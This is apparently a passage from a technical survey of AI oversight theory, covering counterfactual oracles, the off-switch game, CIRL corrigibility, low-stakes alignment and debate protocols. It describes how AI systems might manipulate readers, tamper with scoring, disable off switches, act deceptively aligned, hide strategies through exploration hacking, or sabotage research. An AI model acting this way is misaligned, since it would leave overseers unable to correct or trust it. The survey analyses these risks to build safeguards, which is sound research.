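A fixed point guarantees accuracy and nothing else. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes probability p, the real probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last part vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are honest forecasts. A 10% chance of a run is much better for the depositors than a 90% chance, but the Brier score gives both the same expected loss, 0.09. It rules out 0.6, where the loss is 0.24, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule never favours a fixed point lying between others. A forecaster free to be inaccurate can reduce its loss further by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the real probability 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054.

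A forecaster that takes the probability as given and updates repeatedly has no preference between the three fixed points. If it starts below 0.6, it drifts down to 0.1, and if it starts above 0.6, it climbs to 0.9, so an arbitrary starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a system that picks the outcome to improve its score, and suggest using such forecasters only where there is a single fixed point and it is a good one. Checking that would require knowing how people will react.

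Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one-half, which prevents the outbreak. If the forecast is one-half or lower, they do nothing and the outbreak happens, so every possible forecast is wrong. A fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the probability it brings about, is guaranteed only if that probability changes continuously with the forecast, and here it jumps at one-half.

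### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

People ask about future risks so that they can prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that the ideal answer to such a question becomes false because people act on it. A forecaster asked for a warning should therefore predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, rather than what will happen after it is published.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a system to give one. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst about it, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to set it free. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

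1. The oracle answers a question, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure event" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn reward only when its answer is hidden, and a hidden answer cannot affect the result. Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast does not affect the result, so their assumption holds whenever the oracle can earn reward. Its best answer is therefore the expected result given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers earns the oracle nothing, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with the kind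 of diagram that Farquhar and colleagues later used for MONA. The diagram places the real world beside the world in which nobody reads the answer. The answer affects the real world, but no path leads from there to the oracle's reward.

Here the absence of influence is a requirement that engineers can meet with a random number generator and a secure place to store answers. The scoring system must also resist tampering and be able to judge every question without help from anyone who has read the answer. For instance, to ask whether a medical treatment works, the users must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

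Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, it learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have stayed accurate after publication. A counterfactual oracle that works perfectly can therefore give an investor the wrong figure for the company's actual profit.

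### The cost in data

Restricting training to unread answers also makes examples scarce. If the users hide answers at random, with a 1% chance for each, 1,000 questions provide 10 training examples on average. With only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance of getting none. Hiding half the answers would provide about 500 examples from 1,000 questions, but the users would lose half of what they built the oracle to tell them, and a hidden answer might contain an urgent warning.

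*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to choose its answers. People would never lose an answer, but the forecasts would presumably depend more on that model being right about a situation that never occurs.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains the random hiding in machine-learning terms. Because the oracle cannot predict which answers will become training examples, the hidden cases are a fair sample of all its cases, so good behaviour on them is evidence of good behaviour on the rest. Ten examples are weak evidence, though. If the oracle gave a harmful answer to one question in a hundred, they would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

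### If the oracle cares about later episodes

The safety argument assumes that the oracle cares only about the current episode. If it also valued its reward over the next 1,000 questions, about 10 of which will become training examples, it could give an answer that persuades its readers to make the world more predictable. If this raised each of those 10 or so later rewards by 0.1, the expected gain would be about 1 point. Even if the manipulative answer scored a full point lower when hidden, it would have only a 1% chance of being hidden, so the expected loss would be 0.01. Hiding 10% of answers would raise both figures roughly tenfold and leave manipulation just as attractive.

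Krueger and colleagues used simpler learners to test whether training would produce such an oracle. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai argued that ordinary gradient descent should remove far-sightedness from an oracle, since any sacrifice for a later episode makes the current score worse. Hubinger replied that a system trained to value later steps within an episode might naturally go on to value steps after the episode ends. To rule this out, Dai suggested also setting the discount factor within episodes to zero.

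Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has the same weakness. It chooses from a short list of answers that its users consider safe, so they can read and score every one. If the oracle optimises its score across more than one question, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together.

Several counterfactual oracles can also undermine each other, even if they are all myopic. Suppose two firms each use one to forecast share prices, and each independently hides 1% of its oracle's answers. In 99% of the first oracle's training examples, traders have read the second oracle's forecast. The first oracle then learns to predict a market that is reacting to a system much like itself, and self-fulfilling forecasts can return. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. A single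 user can follow that advice, but competing firms would have to agree to hide their answers at the same times.

Another commenter, Alex Turner, objected that the scoring system is a physical device, so a capable oracle might look for ways to interfere with it. Dai at first thought interference would be unlikely if the system simply compared stored numbers. He then concluded that even an oracle whose goal was to match the true result could try to change that result. Designers would need a system that minimises its error while "pretending that it has no causal influence" on the outcome, and he doubted that training would readily produce something so unnatural.

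### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Later researchers have looked for ways to let people read every forecast. One way is to ask the forecaster what will happen under each action people might take in response. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and will not happen with it, and both statements remain true whatever the officials choose. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action the question specifies. If the question leaves out part of the action, the forecast can still influence the outcome. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but not which dish, and the forecaster can still affect the meal by making her expect to dislike it, so that she orders something cheap.

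Conditional questions also create a new reason to lie. Hudson takes an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the user to choose A and gets an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the user chooses B and never finds out that the claim was false. B's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

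Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. The user takes the action with the most favourable forecast from either of them. If one forecaster lies about A and the other is honest, the user still chooses A, and the liar expects to score about 0.22 less than the other. Steering the user to a more predictable action brings no benefit, because it would raise both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind of scoring can guarantee it.

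In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained on the zero-sum score kept becoming more accurate and useful. Models trained on their own scores alone learned to steer the simulated user, and their accuracy across all actions fell. Hudson has not tested the method on real-world data, and the theorems assume that both forecasters have access to the true probabilities. But two copies of one model may share a mistake, and a score based on the difference between them cannot penalise it.

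Boeken and colleagues propose changing the score so that it penalises inaccuracy but not unpredictability. For a yes-or-no event, this is possible if the user can observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The expected value of the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − q)². In the two-outcome example, that gives an expected loss of 0 for the honest forecast of 0.6 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1, so the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating. The method suits a forecast that applies to many similar loans better than one about a particular bank, whose failure or survival can be observed only once.

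## The off-switch game: a rational human and an uncertain robot

Most of the assumptions so far concern the AI system. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead assume that the person in charge always judges correctly whether an action would benefit them. They prove that a robot that tries to serve this person's preferences, but is unsure what they are, will let the person switch it off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines this proof.

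The result addresses a case of instrumental convergence, in which a robot with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

### The game and the theorem

The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, which may be positive or negative, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

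- act without permission, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting, so that the human can allow it (yielding U) or switch the robot off (yielding 0).

Both players receive the same payoff because the robot's goal is to maximise value for the human. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch.

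Theorem 1 is that deferring to a rational human is never worse than either alternative. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

To prove this, note that deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is not, which is max(U, 0). This is never less than U, so deferring is at least as good as acting. It is also never less than 0, so deferring is at least as good as switching off. If U might be negative, deferring beats acting because the human prevents the loss. If U might be positive, it beats switching off because the human permits the gain. The robot's incentive to defer is its margin over the next best option:

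Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth 6, so Δ is 4. The discount factor does not affect these values because there is only one decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive, but it would learn nothing about U from a random power cut. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

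### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 points the robot gets by acting immediately only if e is below 0.4. Above 0.4, a robot trying to benefit the human does better by disabling the switch.

The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If the robot assigns the action a probability p of being good, where p is above one-half, and the human is wrong with probability e, deferring beats acting by 10(1 − p − e). The robot therefore defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

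| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a rational human | Incentive to defer | Human error rate at which the incentive disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect human, and any chance of human error makes it prefer to act. The theorem also assumes that asking the human carries no penalty. At p = 0.99, a penalty of more than 0.1 for taking the human's time would make the robot act alone.

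Sometimes this is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly confident in its own judgement would treat a competent adult the same way.

A constant error rate is also crude, since people usually take more care when the stakes are higher. The paper therefore considers a "noisily rational" human as well, who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 5, this person errs about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45% of the time when 1 point is. A robot that is 60% confident would defer in the first case and act alone in the second.

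Theorem 2 covers a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's approval tracks the action's value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the overrides were random.

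A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to keep its off switch by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this would make the robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate the human's preferences from signals, and when the human is not fully rational, it again keeps its switch only if it is uncertain.

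### When the robot misreads the human

If the robot can misunderstand the human's answer, the human's rationality does not guarantee that the robot will ask first. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an assistant called Rob that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

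Now suppose that Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes". If this happens with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, which is less than 40 once m exceeds about 1.2%. Rob's mishearing affects the calculation exactly as mistakes by Alice would, even though her judgement is still perfect.

Neth also questions whether the robot would always value information. The theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, but a designer might prefer one that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such a robot can rationally refuse to learn something because the evidence might mislead it. The theorem also assumes that the robot is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, yet exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth argues that if the robot has any doubt about this, there is some situation where it should reject free information. The argument doesn't show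 how common such situations are, so a robot that updates nearly correctly might still defer almost always.

### Private information on each side

The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, relax this assumption but keep the human rational and the payoffs shared. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

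| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 expects to lose 1 on average and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 expects to gain 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most they can achieve without further communication. Always deferring is therefore not optimal, even though the user makes the best decision they can with the information they have.

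The loss comes from a user on version 1.0 refusing legacy code that would have worked. If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user would allow the code exactly when it suited the system. The assistant would then always ask, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, or if the human already knows it, then some optimal plan has the assistant always defer. They also prove that the assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows.

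Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the optimal assistant always asks a user who can see only the first digit. When the user can see the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. The paper also constructs cases in which an assistant defers less because it has less information, and cases in which adding one possible message makes it go from always deferring to almost never deferring. These examples prove that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice.

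In the examples with optimal play, the assistant bypasses the human because this raises their shared payoff. That is harmful only if the payoff omits something the human cares about. The paper considers this a realistic worry because simple payoff functions cannot express all human preferences. A designer who values the ability to stop a system as an end in itself would have to accept a lower payoff to keep that ability.

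### The Oversight Game

The models above also stop after a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a long series of decisions. At each step, an AI system with a fixed way of choosing actions either plays (acts on its own) or asks, and at the same time a human either trusts or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the system asks and the human oversees.

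The main theorem has two assumptions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which the long-run values of the AI system and the human take the form

V(AI) = Φ + D(AI) and V(H) = Φ + D(H)

Φ is a shared quantity called the potential, and neither player's behaviour affects their own D term. The other assumption is the ask-burden assumption, that D(H) does not fall when the AI system switches from asking to playing, which means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

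The local alignment theorem then states that if switching from ask to play in one state does not lower the AI system's value, it does not lower the human's value either. For the proof, suppose the switch raises the AI system's value by 3. The AI system's D term cannot have changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. The human's value changes by 3 plus the change in D(H). That change is at least zero, so the human gains at least 3.

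This calculation also shows that the assumptions together require the human to gain at least as much as the AI system from every such switch, so they already include most of the alignment. Overman and Bayati respond by treating the assumptions as specifications. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions and subtracts a small amount for each request and each act of oversight. The theorem then becomes trivial, because the two values are identical, but the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe.

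They also calculate how much the guarantee weakens when the premises hold only approximately. If the two players' values never differ by more than δ, the human still gains from any switch that raises the AI system's value by more than 2δ. If instead each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the AI system can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). For κ = 0.01, this limit is 0.4 at γ = 0.9 and 4 at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon weakens the guarantee because small differences in reward can add up over more steps.

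Overman and Bayati used 144 simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as placing a trade without a stated amount, to train and test two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI system and one as the human. On 30 tasks held back from training, the AI system asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The models had learned to coordinate their choices. But the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance and set the penalties, and oversight always prevented the harm, so the test is weak evidence of whether real people would notice a risk and correct it.

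### Whether the robot must already have the right goal

Critics object that the off-switch game assumes the hardest part, since its robot already tries to maximise what the human values. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests what happens when a programmer gets this part wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a robot learns a person's preferences while trying to satisfy them.)

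In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code contains a sign error that makes it calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because both figures exceed 1. This causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which outweighs the most the human could gain. Adding an option to shut down doesn't help. The faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but shutdown isn't the best choice under any of the possibilities it considers.

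If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. This works until a faulty robot finds a way to avoid situations where the command applies. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", because people want the button for cases where the designers have made a mistake.

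Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the robot shares the human's goal "by design". Unlike an employee, whose interests may differ from the company's, a machine has only the goals its designers give it. On this view, misalignment arises because nobody can write down the right reward for every situation, and designers can account for this by making the robot uncertain about the reward. Such a robot can recover from a wrong initial guess if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. BoMAI's proofs need a similar condition. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, adds that CIRL implicitly assumes that the human and the robot have the same prior beliefs, which is unlikely even between two people.

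The robot may also stop being uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. This possibility is central to a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI system that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system has a reason to consult people only while it is unsure of the colour.

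A defender can answer that a robot that has correctly learned what people want rarely needs to be stopped, although a person might still know some fact about the world that the robot doesn't. This answer assumes that the robot has learned correctly, and the critics want an off switch that works even if it hasn't.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), also by Nayebi, proposes a design that does not depend on uncertainty about preferences. The agent has separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so it considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards, including those concerning the off switch. An error in the task reward then cannot outweigh the instruction to accept shutdown, but designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

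## Low-stakes decisions, continual training and debate

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano assumes that no single bad action could do lasting harm. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The assumption fails if an AI system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

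The low-stakes assumption separates the problem of providing a reward signal that scores a system's decisions correctly from that of keeping the system well behaved in situations unlike its training. Christiano argues that when stakes are low, continual retraining handles unfamiliar situations, so the main remaining task is to supply a good reward signal.

### Why retraining is enough

Suppose an AI system decides on refunds for a shop, and customers invent a new kind of fraud. The system makes bad decisions for a few days. If the shop scores those decisions correctly and retrains the system on them, the mistakes stop, even if nobody foresaw the fraud, and the total cost is a few days of bad refunds.

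To state this exactly, let Uₜ(y) be the expected total value if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ (rho) be the largest difference in Uₜ between any two outputs, which is the most that one decision can cost. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before the system has learned from a given decision. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the system's regret, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

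ρk√T

The argument starts with an aligned system making every decision, then replaces its decisions with the real system's one at a time. If the aligned system would output aₜ and the real one outputs yₜ, the replacement at step t loses Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), and the total regret is the sum of these losses. Like MONA's approval, Uₜ includes the value of a decision's later effects, so trainers can score each step separately.

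The square root comes from a standard theorem about gradient descent. Large updates make the system overreact to the latest example, while small ones make it adapt too slowly. Updates that shrink in proportion to 1/√t balance these errors, and the average regret then falls in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem requires a convex loss function, one that never curves downwards, and the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for neural networks if the benchmark is the best aligned system that training could find, but he has no proof.

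The table shows what the bound permits if the constant is 1.

| Decisions (T) | Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | Delay (k) | Bound on total regret | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 4,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000,000 | 100 |

In the last row, a single decision that can lose 100,000 makes the guarantee useless. If every other decision can lose at most 1, the worst possible total loss is about 1.1 million, so a bound of 100 million rules out no possible outcome. The system could make 999,999 perfect decisions and still lose 100 times as much as the first row allows by getting the remaining one wrong.

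The assumption therefore leaves out sudden, irreversible failures. A deceptively aligned system that behaves well until it gets one decisive opportunity would have almost no regret beforehand, and retraining it afterwards would be too late. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, also warns that continual training gives only an average-case bound and that single errors could still occur.

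Low-stakes problems can still be serious. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could do great damage there if people could not understand the pieces, because retraining works only if someone can tell which decisions to penalise.

### Debate under optimal play

Debate is one proposal for scoring decisions that people cannot judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judge decides who wins. The hope is that the judge can settle an argument about a question they could not answer alone.

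Their theorem replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, this program can solve the problems in the class P. Given an argument to check, it can settle the problems in NP, which have short, checkable proofs. With a debate of polynomially many turns and optimal play on both sides, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

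A game shows why debate works. Suppose the claim is that Black can force a win. This is true if Black has a move such that, whatever White replies, Black has another good move, and so on to the end. With 10 options per turn and 20 turns, a full check would cover 10²⁰ sequences, but the debaters play out only one. If the claim is true, the debater defending it has a winning move at each of Black's turns, so the judge only has to look at the final position.

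Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge need not read the whole debate. Suppose one debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step in a computation of a million elementary steps, and her opponent, Bob, points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and three one-bit values at that step, so 23 bits are enough. But Bob has to be able to find the mistake, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

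### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

If computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can locate it. The researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

Her example uses a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying, but to win he has to choose a range that contains a factor. If he does, Alice divides that range into ten more.

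Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he only has to be honest about his uncertainty. Their protocol works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, gives her answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks it is that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
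3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

In the example, suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing none while remaining sure that x is not prime. Alice can't tell which range contains the factor either, so she will probably choose one that doesn't, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error is at most 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his errors, so obfuscation gets her very little reward.

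### What prover-estimator debate proves

The main theorem bounds Alice's reward in terms of the number of rounds, d, and a measure of fragility, ρ (a different quantity from Christiano's ρ). If Alice is honest, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the proportion of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error. Ignoring η, an Alice who is right 80% of the time can be sure of no more than 80% of the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice.

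The guarantee for an honest Alice requires two assumptions, provability and stability. Provability means she can answer every subclaim she uses. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one wrong study is enough, so ρ is 50. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must be correct, has a ρ of 100.

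Bob can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by slightly doubting many of its subclaims. Because the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety. They suggest handling mathematics separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

A second theorem shows that at equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, or more than 95% if ε is 0.01. It requires that provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and that training come comparably close to equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and five rounds, that fraction is only about one question in 410,000. Debate might tolerate more failures in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

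The amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him, because the proof constructs him using a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step.

The preprint's original theorem was also wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

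### Later results on debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or chooses a subclaim for the next round. Suppose she falsely claims that most studies support her, and says that two-thirds do. At most half really do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the studies. If Bob picks one of her supposedly supporting studies at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie.

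Over five rounds, Bob's chance of following a lie all the way to the judge is at least 1 in 1,024. By comparison, checking every subclaim, with 99 per round, would mean examining about 9.5 billion. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is each debater's best policy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not inspect. Further progress would therefore require an assumption about how people judge.

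Even a good protocol may be hard to learn. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know how the judge decides and learn only from the verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

Wrong verdicts make learning much harder. If debaters would make 10 mistakes while learning a problem from a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts can lead them to make on the order of 1,000. In ordinary online learning, where the learner eventually sees the answers, the comparable figure is about 140, ignoring constants. These figures are for the worst case, where errors can fall anywhere, so they do not show how much a typical judge's mistakes would matter.

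### Nayebi's objections

Nayebi also stresses that debate requires a correct and unbiased human judge. He adds that the theory of interactive proofs, on which debate draws, applies to mathematically precise problems, where a verifier can check exactly whether an answer is wrong.

His more technical objection is that the theorem IP = PSPACE can fail when the computation consults a black box, such as human judgement. By this theorem, a weak verifier can check the claims of a single all-powerful prover on any problem in PSPACE. The objection is weaker against the 2018 debate theorem, which uses two opponents and does not need IP = PSPACE. The theorems about prover-estimator debate include the black box from the start.

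An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, limits the computing power that an honest debater needs, but the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. Nayebi objects that this excludes tasks where an AI system can efficiently find a good strategy but no such argument of reasonable length exists. The 2026 paper *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* points to another limit of efficient debaters, showing that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient reduces to a protocol with a single prover and the same guarantees.

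Nobody seems to have replied directly to Nayebi. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call writing out the full argument "a significant sacrifice", and prover-estimator debate no longer requires it. This answers only part of the objection, because a checkable argument must still exist.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The argument has four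 main claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium | A proof that efficient debaters can reach one, and evidence that the system has not avoided highly rewarded strategies | A proof that ordinary training finds it, and any reliable method for obtaining the evidence |
| At that equilibrium, the system errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A debate theorem, tests of human judges and evidence of stability | Evidence that real research questions are stable and that judges have no serious systematic bias |
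| In use, the error rate stays below ε | Continual retraining | A regret bound that applies to neural networks |
| The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate | Secure surroundings and an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | A tested estimate for a real system |

The first claim requires ruling out exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For instance, a debater might withhold a strong counter-argument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues list possible checks, such as training Bob further against a fixed Alice to see whether her reward falls, but they call the lack of robust guarantees a major gap.

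For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counter-argument and asks a judge about each one. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but not that the process finds the truth. A debater might change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim would miss the change.

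Debate helped judges in some early experiments but not in others, as reviewed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). According to Buhl and colleagues, the gains so far have come when debaters could see information that the judge could not, and have not carried over to settings where debaters had little or no such advantage.

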